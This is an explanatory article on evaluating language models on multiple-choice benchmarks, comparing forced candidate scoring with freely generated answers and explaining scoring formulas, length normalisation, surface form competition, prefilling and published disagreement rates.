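# Forced candidate scoring and free generation: why a language model's two answers can disagree, and how to check

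## Two ways to read a model's answer

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers and outside researchers test these models on question sets called benchmarks, many of which are multiple-choice. An evaluator can read a model's answer to a multiple-choice question in two ways. In (forced) candidate scoring, the evaluator computes the probability the model gives to each answer on a fixed list and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. In free generation, the model writes its answer piece by piece, and that answer may not be on the list.

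The two readings often disagree, even for the same model and question. A forced-choice evaluation may cover many thousands of items, but the people who rely on it usually want to know what the model would write. The evaluator can check this with little work by letting the model freely answer a small sample of the items and comparing each answer with the forced scores for that item.

### Tokens, probabilities and decoding

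Language models work on tokens, which are short words, parts of longer words, or punctuation marks. For any input, the model outputs a raw number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. Evaluators mostly work with the logarithms of these probabilities. A token with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of −0.69, and a token with probability 0.1 has −2.30, so values nearer zero mean more probable text. For an answer of several tokens, the log-probabilities are added. If the first token has probability 0.5 and the second, given the first, has probability 0.2, the whole answer has probability 0.1 and a log-probability of −0.69 + (−1.61) = −2.30.

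To score a text, the evaluator appends it to the prompt and reads off the probability the model assigns to each token of the text. One pass through the model is enough, because the model computes a next-token distribution at every input position at once. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe this procedure in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, as implemented in their widely used software library, lm-eval.

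Generation is slower because the software picks a token, adds it to the prompt, runs the model again and repeats until some stopping point. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle it gives one fixed output per question. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At 1 the distribution is unchanged, and lower values push the output towards the greedy one.

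How a model responds to a question also depends on whether it is a base model or an instruction-tuned one. A base model has only been pretrained, which means trained to continue very large amounts of existing text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests and suitable replies. Given a bare question, a base model may well continue with a second question, because exam papers list questions one after another. An instruction-tuned model will normally reply, though it may open with a pleasantry or decline to answer.

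### One question, read twice

Suppose a prompt asks which planet has the hottest surface, lists "A. Mercury", "B. Venus", "C. Mars" and "D. Jupiter", and ends with "Answer:". The model's next-token probabilities, invented for this example, are 0.24 for "A", 0.19 for "B", 0.02 for "C" and 0.01 for "D". The remaining 0.54 is on tokens that are not option letters, including 0.40 on "The".

Label scoring, the form of candidate scoring that compares only the option letters, ignores "The" and returns A, Mercury, which is wrong. Greedy decoding starts with "The", the most probable token, and might produce "The hottest planet is Venus, because its thick atmosphere traps heat", which an evaluator would record as B. A third option is content scoring, which compares the probabilities of the full answer texts ("Mercury", "Venus" and so on). It may give either answer, depending on how the evaluator corrects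 for answer length.

Both answers are computed correctly. Label scoring finds the most probable of the four letters, even if the four together have little probability, whereas greedy decoding chooses each token from the whole vocabulary. The lm-eval library can also check whether greedy decoding from the prompt would produce a given candidate token for token. In the example, "A" is the most probable of the four letters but fails this check.

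The two answers sometimes disagree in practice. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) give an example in which an instruction-tuned model gave the letter C the highest probability but wrote A as its answer.

### Options shown or hidden

The planet prompt listed its four options, but it could have left them out. The evaluator decides separately whether to show the options in the prompt and whether to score candidate answers or have the model generate one. People often treat these as a single decision because "multiple-choice" suggests both a visible list and a forced choice.

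Candidate scoring can be done with or without listing the options in the prompt. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, calls these the "multiple-choice formulation" and the "cloze formulation". In the multiple-choice formulation, the prompt lists the options with labels and the evaluator scores the labels. In the cloze formulation, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator scores each answer text separately as a continuation. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the order of the options cannot affect a cloze result, because the prompt doesn't include them. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, add a hybrid, in which the prompt lists the options without letters and the evaluator scores the full texts. Scoring labels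 requires listing the options, because a label such as "B" would otherwise refer to nothing.

Models can also generate answers with or without options to choose from. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports a test in which chatbots answered one day's news questions twice, once with options and once without, producing 850 pairs of answers. Three language models graded the answers given without options, and at least one of them was also among the chatbots tested.

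The table classifies some common evaluations. MMLU has exam-style questions in 57 subjects, ARC has school science questions, and GSM8K has 8,500 elementary math word problems.

| | Answer scored | Answer generated |
|---|---|---|
| **Options shown** | MMLU in its original form (label scoring); the hybrid form (content scoring) | The written answers in Wang and colleagues; the news test with options |
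| **Options hidden** | ARC in the cloze form that the GPT-3 paper introduced in 2020 (content scoring) | GSM8K; the news test without options |

A benchmark's name is not enough to determine which cell a result belongs to. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) tests 22 models on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, and runs every benchmark in both scored forms. The choice of form can greatly affect the score. Biderman and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B, an older base model, scored 72.4% on the easier part of ARC with the cloze prompt and 26.5%, about chance, with listed options and label scoring. Both runs used candidate scoring, so free generation did not contribute to the 46-point difference.

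A comparison between diagonally opposite cells of the table is hard to interpret because it changes both how the options are presented and how the answer is read. In *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a benchmark of healthcare exam questions, models did notably worse when the evaluators scored each option by itself than when the models wrote an answer to a prompt. The paper attributes part of the loss to the missing alternatives, because a model cannot eliminate options it cannot see. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed. A free-generation check meant to test the scoring should therefore present the options as they were in the forced run.

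A common practice between forced candidate scoring and free generation is what Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) call restricted generation in *QSTN*, a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models. The prompt instructs the model to reply with one of the options and nothing else, and the software may also block every other token. The model still generates its answer, but with blocking it can only give a listed option, so the result has more in common with candidate scoring than you might expect of a generated answer.

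### Equal accuracy, different answers

Evaluators can compare the two readings by their scores or by their answers. The accuracy gap is the difference between the share of correct answers under one reading and the share under the other. The disagreement rate is the share of items on which the two readings give different answers, whether or not either is correct. Ten invented items show how far apart these two figures can be:

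| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | B | D | A | C | B | A | C | D | B | A |
| Candidate scoring | B | D | A | C | B | A | C | B | A | C |
| Free generation | B | D | A | C | B | D | A | D | B | D |

Each reading is right on seven of the ten items, so the accuracy gap is zero. But the two readings give different answers on items 6 to 10, a disagreement rate of 50%. Only the scored answer is right on items 6 and 7, and only the written answer is right on items 8 and 9. On item 10, the two readings give different wrong answers.

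Let *b* be the number of items that only candidate scoring gets right, *c* the number that only free generation gets right, and *d* the number on which both are wrong with different answers. For *n* items, the accuracy gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and the disagreement rate is (*b* + *c* + *d*)/*n*. Since *b* and *c* offset each other in the gap but add together in the disagreement rate, the disagreement rate is always at least as large as the size of the gap, and it can be high even when the gap is small.

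Real results follow the same arithmetic. On MMLU, Wang and colleagues measured 52.0% accuracy from the text and 51.2% from the letter probabilities for one Mistral model, with different answers on 15.1% of items. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) gives the full counts for a different kind of comparison, between a small specialised verifier and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both used to check whether a source supports a claim. Over 495 claims, their raw accuracies were 79.8% and 78.4%. Their verdicts differed on 75 claims, of which only the verifier got 41 right and only Astra got 34 right. The systems were not interchangeable despite their close scores, since the verifier also passed considerably more unsupported claims.

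The accuracy gap may be enough for a reader who only needs benchmark accuracy. The disagreement rate is the relevant figure for any use that depends on particular answers, such as finding which topics a model gets wrong. It is also the only one of the two available for questions that have no correct answer, such as survey questions about opinions.

Both figures relate to validity, a term from psychological testing. Convergent validity is how closely two measurements agree when they are meant to capture the same thing. Ecological validity is how well a test result reflects behaviour in real use. Biderman and colleagues think generation may be the better guide to real use, because in most applications the model writes text.

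### Why evaluators score candidates

Candidate scoring is popular partly because it can take less compute than free generation. A question with *k* answer texts takes at most *k* passes through the model, and when the candidates are single letters, one pass gives all their probabilities. A written answer takes a pass for every token.

Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026), in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, give further reasons to use scoring. Scoring returns the same number each time, whereas generated text depends on the decoding settings. Scoring also needs no grader, meaning a rule, classifier, person or model that interprets a free answer or judges whether it is correct. A rigid rule that looks for a bare letter may miss a correct choice inside a full sentence. Their last reason, that ranking by likelihood reduces the influence of option order, holds for cloze prompts, which contain no option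 order, but does not carry over to label scoring. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the options of survey questions, the letter scores were less stable than the written answers in five of six models.

The strongest case for candidate scoring is in evaluating base models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, notes that scoring is more common in pretraining evaluation because models at that stage lack the question-and-answer format needed for matching a written answer. Scoring still shows whether a model ranks the right answer above the wrong ones. It can also show progress before the ranking changes. As Qian and colleagues explain, the probability of the correct answer may rise steadily during training while accuracy stays flat, until that answer becomes the most probable candidate. Developers of base models also try more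 than one form of scoring. The evaluation in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) runs each multiple-choice task both with labels and as cloze, and keeps the better result.

### Closed models and the CompMath-MCQ case

Candidate scoring requires access to the model's probabilities. An evaluator can get these from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. With a closed model, the evaluator gets only what the developer's programming interface (API) returns. The reference page for OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes a setting that returns log-probabilities for output tokens, the tokens the model writes. This setting does not return the probability of a text the evaluator supplies, which content scoring needs.

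Label scoring can sometimes avoid the problem. If the API lists the most probable alternatives for each token, the evaluator can let the model write one token and look for the option letters in that list. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports a version of this with "yes" and "no" on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Even with only two candidates, a few items were excluded because one of the words was missing from the list.

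Access to log-probabilities is shrinking. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google withdrew them starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI cut the number of listed alternatives from 20 in GPT-4o to 5 in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and these two newer models return log-probabilities only in some configurations. In the claim-checking study, GPT-6 Astra rejected the request for log-probabilities. Outside evaluators therefore have to rely on written answers for many of the most capable models.

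Benchmarks that cover both kinds of model then mix the two readings. One example is CompMath-MCQ, which Raimondi and colleagues released in March 2026. It has 1,500 new three-option questions in graduate-level computational mathematics. For five open-weight models, the authors ranked the answer texts by length-adjusted log-likelihood. They describe the prompt as holding the question and the candidates as the answer texts, which would put these runs in the scored, options-hidden cell. For three closed models, they listed the options, told the model to write only the number of its choice inside a tag, and set the temperature to 0. They counted a reply in the wrong format as an error.

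All eight results appear in one table. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads with 90.9%, GPT-5 has 90.6%, and the best open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, has 89.4%. The authors conclude that a gap between open-weight and proprietary models persists. The gap may be real, but a change of format alone can shift scores by much more than 1.5 points, and the published results don't include any model tested both ways. The closed models saw the options and could work by elimination, but unlike the open-weight models, they could also lose points for formatting. These effects work in opposite directions, and their net size is unknown. The authors could have estimated it by giving the open-weight models the closed models' prompt on a sample of the questions and comparing the written choices with the scored ones.

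## How candidate scoring picks a winner

Candidate scoring ranks the answers on a list by a score, and several formulas for this score are in common use. Different formulas can produce different winners from the same model, question and list. When a forced choice differs from a written answer, the formula may be the reason, so a free-generation check should start by finding out which formula the forced run used.

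### The scoring rules

Label scoring has the simplest formula. For a prompt *q* that lists the options, it is:

label score = log P(letter | *q*)

Each answer letter is one token, so the length of the answer texts doesn't directly affect the score. But the model has to match its preferred answer to the right letter, and Qian and colleagues note that small base models have not yet learned this format.

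In content scoring, the basic score of an answer *a* with the tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ is the summed log-probability of its text:

sum = log P(*a*₁ | *q*) + log P(*a*₂ | *q*, *a*₁) + … + log P(*a*ₙ | *q*, *a*₁ … *a*ₙ₋₁)

This is the log-probability that the model, sampling at temperature 1, would begin its reply with exactly this text. Since a log-probability is never above zero, each further token lowers the sum or at best leaves it unchanged. Evaluators often divide by length to offset this:

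mean per token = sum / *n*

mean per byte = sum / (number of bytes in *a*)

A byte is a unit of computer storage, and in plain English text each character takes one. EleutherAI, the research group behind the lm-eval library, explains in its blog post *multiple choice normalization* why the library uses bytes. Models split text into tokens differently, so two models could give every text the same probability and still have different per-token means. The library reports accuracy under the sum as "acc" and under the per-byte mean as "acc_norm". GPT-3's developers used the per-token mean for most tasks.

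The last formula subtracts the answer's log-probability under a neutral prompt *q*₀, such as "Answer:".

neutral-corrected score = sum − log P(*a* | *q*₀)

Researchers call this pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. Computing it takes an extra pass through the model for each answer.

### One list, three winners

Suppose a list has three answers, X, Y and Z, with the invented values below. The winner under each rule is in bold.

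| Answer | Tokens | Sum | Mean per token | Log-probability under neutral prompt | Neutral-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | **−3.0** | −3.0 | −4.0 | +1.0 |
| Y | 4 | −6.0 | **−1.5** | −8.0 | +2.0 |
| Z | 3 | −5.4 | −1.8 | −11.4 | **+6.0** |

X wins on the sum because its whole text is the most probable, at about 5%, while Y and Z are both below 0.5%. Y wins on the mean because its tokens have a typical probability of 22% each, against 17% for Z and 5% for X. Z wins on the corrected score because the question raises its probability the most. Z has a probability of about 1 in 90,000 under the neutral prompt, and the question makes it about 400 times more probable. The question makes Y only 7 times more probable and X less than 3 times.

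The mean also depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. If another tokeniser split Y into three tokens with the same total, Y's mean would fall to −2.0 and Z would win on the mean as well.

The choice of scoring rule can change a study's conclusion. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) trained a separate add-on to a small language model for each participant, using web pages from that person's search history. They then tested whether the model answered 36 knowledge questions as the person had. With per-token means, the share of matching answers rose by 5 percentage points after training. With a per-token version of the neutral-corrected score, it fell by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that the 5-point gain came from a preference for generic answer texts, not from any likeness to the person.

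Label scoring would have hidden what the same models had learned. On a control set of four-option questions, Wigbels and colleagues found that the models with add-ons got 70% to 72% right when scored by comparing answer texts, but 25%, the chance level, when scored by comparing letters.

### Length effects

Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, finds that dividing by length often over-corrects and gives longer answers an advantage. One possible reason is that the later tokens of an answer are often easy to predict. After "the United States of", the word "America" has a probability close to 1, so it barely changes the sum but raises the mean. Oostermeijer proposes Bayesian accuracy, which computes each candidate's probability under an explicit assumption about how long answers tend to be. It needs no extra passes through the model, and it showed less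 length bias than either the sum or the mean across the benchmarks tested.

Even small differences in length can affect the result. *Under the Influence* (2026) uses pairs of sentences to test whether models have learned particular points of grammar. The study's tokeniser splits "himself" into two tokens but keeps the other reflexive pronouns whole, so models pass too many of the affected pairs when token scores are summed. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, reports nearly the same accuracy with and without dividing scores by the answer's length in bytes when the answers had comparable lengths. When the lengths varied slightly, dividing by bytes unexpectedly lowered accuracy for most models.

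A correction can also raise accuracy on some questions and lower it on others. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tests length division and the neutral correction on models that take both images and text and tended to favour longer options. Both corrections raised accuracy on questions where the correct answer was the shorter option and lowered it where the correct answer was the longer one. On average, accuracy rose slightly or fell.

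The effect also appears on questions without a correct answer. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares two profiles of a model's values, one based on its responses to scenarios and one on a 40-item questionnaire. Across eight models, the average rank correlation between the two profiles was 0.31 with summed scores and −0.04 with per-token means. The study's main finding, that the two profiles agree poorly, held under both rules.

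Evaluators who write their own candidates can avoid most of this by making them equally long. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) trained models to recognise whether a text came from a model stored at 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit precision. It gave all the candidate answers the same format and number of tokens. The sum and the per-token mean then always have the same winner. The neutral-corrected score can still have a different one, because one candidate may be a more common phrase than another.

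### Surface form competition

The wording of an answer also affects its score. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model divides its probability among all possible texts, including many that mean the same thing, while the list contains only one wording of each answer. The paper calls this effect surface form competition. In its example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "whirlpool bath", "puddle", "cup" and "coffee cup". A model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", a good answer that isn't on the list. This leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can win even though the model gives baths in general the higher probability.

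Another example from the same paper, in which GPT-3 scored reasons why a bar had closed, shows the size of the effect. The log-probability was about −16 for "it was 3 AM" and about −20 for "it was 3:30AM", so the second wording was about 55 times less probable despite meaning almost the same thing. When GPT-3 instead scored the statement that the bar had closed, placed after each reason, both log-probabilities were about −12.

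The neutral correction is meant to cancel this effect, since an unusual wording is also improbable under the neutral prompt. Holtzman and colleagues found that probabilities computed without any prompt varied wildly, so they used a short phrase suited to each task, such as "because" for questions about causes. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the corrected score was the best or joint best rule on 62.5% to 87% of the datasets, depending on the model. But no rule won everywhere, as three of the results for the largest GPT-3 show:

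| Dataset | Sum | Mean per token | Neutral-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | **58.0%** |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 57.6% | **77.2%** | 53.5% |
| ARC, easier part (school science) | **73.5%** | 67.0% | 63.3% |

The paper suggests that the differences come from how people built the datasets. The wrong endings in HellaSwag are machine-written and often oddly phrased, so an ending's fluency is a clue to whether it is correct. Many answers in the easier part of ARC are stock phrases, which suits a rule that favours probable text.

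It is less certain that surface form competition explains the gains from the correction. One test reversed a dataset of causes and effects, so that the model scored the same fixed sentence after each candidate. Wordings can't compete in this version, and all the scoring rules pick the same candidate. If competition had been lowering the plain sum's accuracy, that accuracy should have risen. It rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the largest (from 85.2% to 83.6%). The reversed sentences may be less natural, which would hide some of the benefit of removing competition, but the test doesn't settle the cause.

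Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition can change the winner at all. Let *M* be the total probability of the listed answers. Other wordings can hold at most 1 − *M*, so competition cannot change the winner if

1 − *M* < P(top answer) − P(runner-up)

For example, if "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 remains. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would total 0.45 and still lose.

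Listing the options in the prompt raises *M* considerably. For instruction-tuned models that saw the options and two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the questions in each of three datasets. The neutral correction always raised accuracy when the options were hidden, but it generally lowered the accuracy of the strongest models, which did best with the options shown. Wiegreffe and colleagues also note that the correction gives an artificially low score to an answer that is right for many different questions.

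Those models are now old, but newer results also suggest that the correction is less useful for larger models. Qian and colleagues compared pairs of evaluation setups that differed in only one way. For base models with 2 billion parameters, the corrected score separated models from chance better than the alternative in 66% of comparisons. For models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it did so in 17%, although that figure is based on only three models.

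### Scoring from the first step alone

Content scoring processes every answer text, which becomes expensive when the list is long. Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring from Logits*, evaluate a shortcut that needs only the prompt. For each candidate, the evaluator looks up its tokens' logits *z* at the first step of the reply and combines them in one of four ways:

first token = *z*(*a*₁)

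last token = *z*(*a*ₙ)

sum of logits = *z*(*a*₁) + … + *z*(*a*ₙ)

average of logits = [*z*(*a*₁) + … + *z*(*a*ₙ)] / *n*

These values all come from the first position of the reply. For an answer with the two tokens "whirlpool" and "bath", the shortcut uses the logit of "bath" as the first token, whereas content scoring uses the probability of "bath" after "whirlpool". Summing raw logits is also a problem because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but shifts the sums of long candidates more than those of short ones.

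The four shortcuts did badly on models that could answer in words. On ARC, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B scored 91.7% when it generated its answers but only 35% to 39% with the shortcuts. The base version of Mistral 7B scored higher with the shortcuts (48% to 54%) than with generation (29.3%). According to the paper, base models often struggled with the answer format, so their written answers did not reflect their knowledge. Part of each gap may come from the set-up, because a generated answer could be an option's letter or its text, while the shortcuts used only the text.

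Instruction tuning raised Llama's accuracy on ARC with free generation from 55.5% to 91.7%, but it did not improve the shortcuts' accuracy, which was 43% to 52% on the base model. The shortcuts are therefore a poor way to predict what an instruction-tuned model would write. Their main advantage is speed. When choosing diagnoses from 94,739 medical codes, the base Mistral model took 424 seconds per case with generation and 7 to 19 seconds with the shortcuts.

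### Comparing methods on the same items

Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, compared five ways of obtaining an answer. They tested four models on seven aspects of language use, including irony, humour and metaphor, with 20 to 40 items for each. The five methods were label scoring, several forms of content scoring, free generation with the answers classified by hand, having the model rate each option on a five-point scale, and measuring how similar the model's internal representations of the prompt and the option were.

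Label scoring gave the highest accuracy for three of the models. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did slightly better with free generation, the best result in the study, and content scoring also beat label scoring for this model. For another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, the best method varied with the aspect of language tested. The choice of method seemed to matter more for the weaker models. The study recommends against the rating method, which uses more resources and brings no clear benefit.

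They see this variation as a risk for research generally, because researchers who can choose a method after seeing the results may report the most favourable result, even without meaning to. They recommend committing to a method in advance. Their own comparison is small and limited to English. It also changes the prompt along with the scoring method, since the prompts listed the options for label scoring but not for content scoring.

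Differences in setup can reverse a ranking of models. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian base models under two setups and got largely opposite rankings, with a Kendall's tau of −0.6 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order). The setups differed in five ways, including length normalisation and whether the prompt listed the options, so the scoring rule is only one possible cause.

### Statements ranked by perplexity

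*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest recent comparison of scored and prompted answers. It covers 95 open-weight models, both base and instruction-tuned, with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, and 88,910 questions from ten multiple-choice datasets.

The authors had a language model, gpt-oss-20b, turn every answer option into a statement. The planet question from the previous section would yield "The planet with the hottest surface is Venus" and three matching sentences about the other planets. Each model then processed each statement by itself, without the question or the other options. The statement with the lowest perplexity counted as the model's choice. For a statement of *N* tokens, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ (here *n* = *N*), the formula is

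perplexity = exp(−[log P(*x*₁) + log P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log P(*x*ₙ | *x*₁ … *x*ₙ₋₁)] / *N*)

The statement with the lowest perplexity always has the highest mean log-probability per token, so choosing by lowest perplexity is the same as scoring whole sentences by their per-token mean. For the prompted answers, the authors gave each model the question and its options, asked for only the letter of the correct option, and used greedy decoding. They extracted the choice with a text-matching rule and counted replies with more than one answer as errors.

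Accuracy from ranking the statements by perplexity rose slowly with model size and levelled off well below the best prompted results. Instruction tuning made little difference to it. Prompted accuracy rose steeply with size, so prompting was often much less accurate than ranking for small models but far more accurate for large ones. Prompting overtook ranking at a smaller size in instruction-tuned models than in base models. The pattern was similar on all ten datasets, although the size at which prompting overtook ranking varied. For most models, the two best statements had almost equal perplexities, so the winner often had only a tiny lead.

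A control experiment on 51 models kept the question and the full list of options in the prompt and scored each option as a continuation. Accuracy rose with model size much as prompted accuracy did, with no significant difference between the slopes (p = 0.58). The gap in the main experiment therefore seems to come from removing the question and options, not from scoring itself. An ordinary forced-choice run with listed options is closer to this control than to the main experiment.

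However, the control does not make the two readings interchangeable. Finding no difference between two slopes doesn't prove they are equal, and scored and prompted accuracy correlated only moderately across models (0.54). The comparison also covers only accuracy, not how often a model's scored and written answers differed on the same question.

Bondielli and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only multiple-choice questions and open-weight models, that some model families are over-represented at certain sizes, and that the amount of training data, which they could not account for, may explain part of the trend. They also describe the control as preliminary. Another possible weakness is that a language model wrote the statements. In a sample of 900 items, two other models rated 99% of the statements as keeping their meaning, and one classified 95% of items as having a shared sentence structure.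 Differences in wording and competition between paraphrases may still have affected the perplexities, and the researchers did not apply a neutral correction. They present the ranking as one signal among several, not as a direct measure of knowledge, a question on which researchers disagree.

### The best of the list

These formulas can only find the best answer on the list. Suppose every sum in the X, Y and Z example were lower by 10, which would make each answer about 22,000 times less probable. X would still win on the sum, Y on the mean and Z on the corrected score. But Z's corrected score would fall from +6.0 to −4.0, which means that the question would make even this winner less probable than the neutral prompt does.

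The same problem arises if the correct answer is missing from the list, because one of the wrong answers must then win. Content scoring with the options hidden also has trouble with "all of the above". Holtzman and colleagues point out that the model cannot consider the options together, so "all" has nothing to refer to.

Converting the scores into percentages that add up to 100 over the list doesn't help either. In the example, X gets 88% of the total under the sum both before and after the change. Qian and colleagues distinguish this relative percentage from the probability of the answer itself. In the example, that probability falls from 5% to about 0.0002%, and the rest of the model's probability is on texts outside the list. An evaluator who saves only the winners, or only the relative percentages, cannot tell afterwards which case produced them.

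## Why the written answer can differ from the top-scored candidate

Suppose a prompt lists four lettered options and asks an instruction-tuned model to pick one. The table gives invented probabilities for the first token of the reply.

| First token | Probability | Share among the letters |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.55 | |
| "I" (opening a refusal) | 0.25 | |
| A | 0.01 | 5% |
| B | 0.06 | 30% |
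| C | 0.09 | **45%** |
| D | 0.04 | 20% |

Label scoring ignores the first two rows, rescales the other four to add up to 100%, and returns C with 45%. But the four letters together have only 20% of the probability, so the model would start its reply with C 9 times in 100. Greedy decoding starts with "Sure" and may produce "Sure! The answer is A."

That final A comes from a later distribution, which also depends on the words already written. A can have a probability of 0.60 after "Sure! The answer is", even though it was the least probable letter at the start.

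The model could instead sample its reply at temperature 1. If every reply starting with "Sure" ended in A and every reply starting with "I" were a refusal, 56% of the replies would give A, 25% would be refusals and only 9% would give C, the top-scored candidate.

In this example, opening phrases and refusals account for the whole difference. In practice, the written answer can also be something not on the candidate list, a bias toward certain letters can distort the scores, sampling can pick a less probable token, and reasoning before the answer can change it.

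### Measurements from 2024

The best-known measurements come from 2024 and tested models that are now old. In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues took 414 questions about public issues from a collection of Pew Research Center surveys. They put each question to six instruction-tuned models ten times, with the options in a different order each time. They also tried four versions of the instructions. The first three were increasingly strict, telling the model to select one option, to give only a single letter, or to start its answer with a single letter. The fourth added a sample question with its answer. The models wrote their answers with greedy decoding, and a classifier identified the option each answer chose.

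Wang and colleagues told the models to answer MMLU questions with only a single letter. The top-scored letter differed from the written choice in 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and in 13.3% for the 70-billion version.

| Model | Disagreement rate | Accuracy, written answers | Accuracy, label scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
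| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Label scoring underrated every model, and it underrated the two smaller Llama models by 6 to 7 points.

Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, made a similar comparison with ten base and instruction-tuned models. On MMLU, the top-scored label matched the generated answer on 25.2% of questions for the first LLaMA 7B, a base model, and on 84.5% for the chat version of Llama 2 70B. Agreement was higher on Belebele, a reading comprehension test, reaching 93.4% for the same chat model. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered agreement for all four models tested this way.

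The two studies report very different disagreement rates for similar models. For the chat version of Llama 2 7B on MMLU, Wang and colleagues found 51.4% disagreement, while the figures from Lyu and colleagues imply 18.6%. For Mistral's instruction-tuned 7B model, Wang and colleagues found the lower rate, 10% to 15%, compared with 60.8% in the study by Lyu and colleagues. The prompts are a likely reason. Lyu and colleagues ended their label-scoring prompt with "The correct answer is", which may have led Llama 2 to skip its usual opening words. Wang and colleagues asked for a single letter, an instruction that Mistral followed well. Because the disagreement rate depends on the prompt as well as the model, a published rate is a poor substitute for a measurement on the evaluator's own prompt.

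### Opening phrases

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the first token can mislead an evaluator. The most probable token may be a word such as "Sure" instead of an option letter. Or it may match an option letter but be used as an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C", which label scoring would record as A.

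They also found that the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was a valid option letter for 9.5% of MMLU questions with Llama 3.1 8B and 10.7% with Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. Llama's label-scored accuracy was still 63.1%, so its ranking of the letters contained information about the right answer, even though the model would rarely have started its reply with a letter.

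The simplest remedy is a stricter instruction. In *My Answer is C*, five of the six models showed less disagreement on the survey questions under the strictest instruction than under the loosest. But a stricter instruction can raise or lower label-scored accuracy, depending on the model. When Cappelletti and colleagues added a request to answer only with one of the options, Gemma 2 9B's label-scored accuracy on MMLU rose from 33.9% to 70.2%, while Mistral Nemo 12B's fell from 65.1% to 58.1%.

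Another remedy is to read the letter probabilities at a later position. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Look at the Text*, a follow-up study of four models on MMLU. Llama 2 always began with a space and Gemma 7B usually began by repeating "Answer:", so they also scored the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. This made the scored answers slightly more stable across prompt changes, but still less stable than the written ones. A fixed position also works only for a model that nearly always opens the same way.

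### Prefilled answers

An evaluator can also use prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply, such as "The correct option is:", and scoring the letters after them. In the worked example, this would skip "Sure" and give a distribution closer to the one in which A has 0.60.

With prefilling, Llama 3.1's most probable token was a valid letter on 99.3% of MMLU questions, up from 9.5%. For Phi-4, the share rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%. Cappelletti and colleagues tested eight models on 14 benchmarks. Prefilling raised the average label-scored accuracy of all eight, by between 1.8 points (Ministral 8B) and 25.9 points (Gemma 2 9B).

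On three of these benchmarks, the prefilled scores were often about as accurate as free answers that other language models had sorted into options, and sometimes more accurate. Two methods can be equally accurate and still give different answers to some questions, and where the prefilled scores were more accurate, some of the answers must have differed.

Prefilling also hides refusals. In the worked example, it skips the opening "I" as well as "Sure", so the result omits the 25% of replies that would have been refusals. This may not matter to an evaluator who wants to know which option the model favours, but it does matter for predicting what users will see.

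The technique can fail completely. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) tests how models choose a number from a range. In one condition, Mistral-7B-Instruct was given a prefilled opening, and its probability of producing a valid number on its own was below 0.0001 at every range tested.

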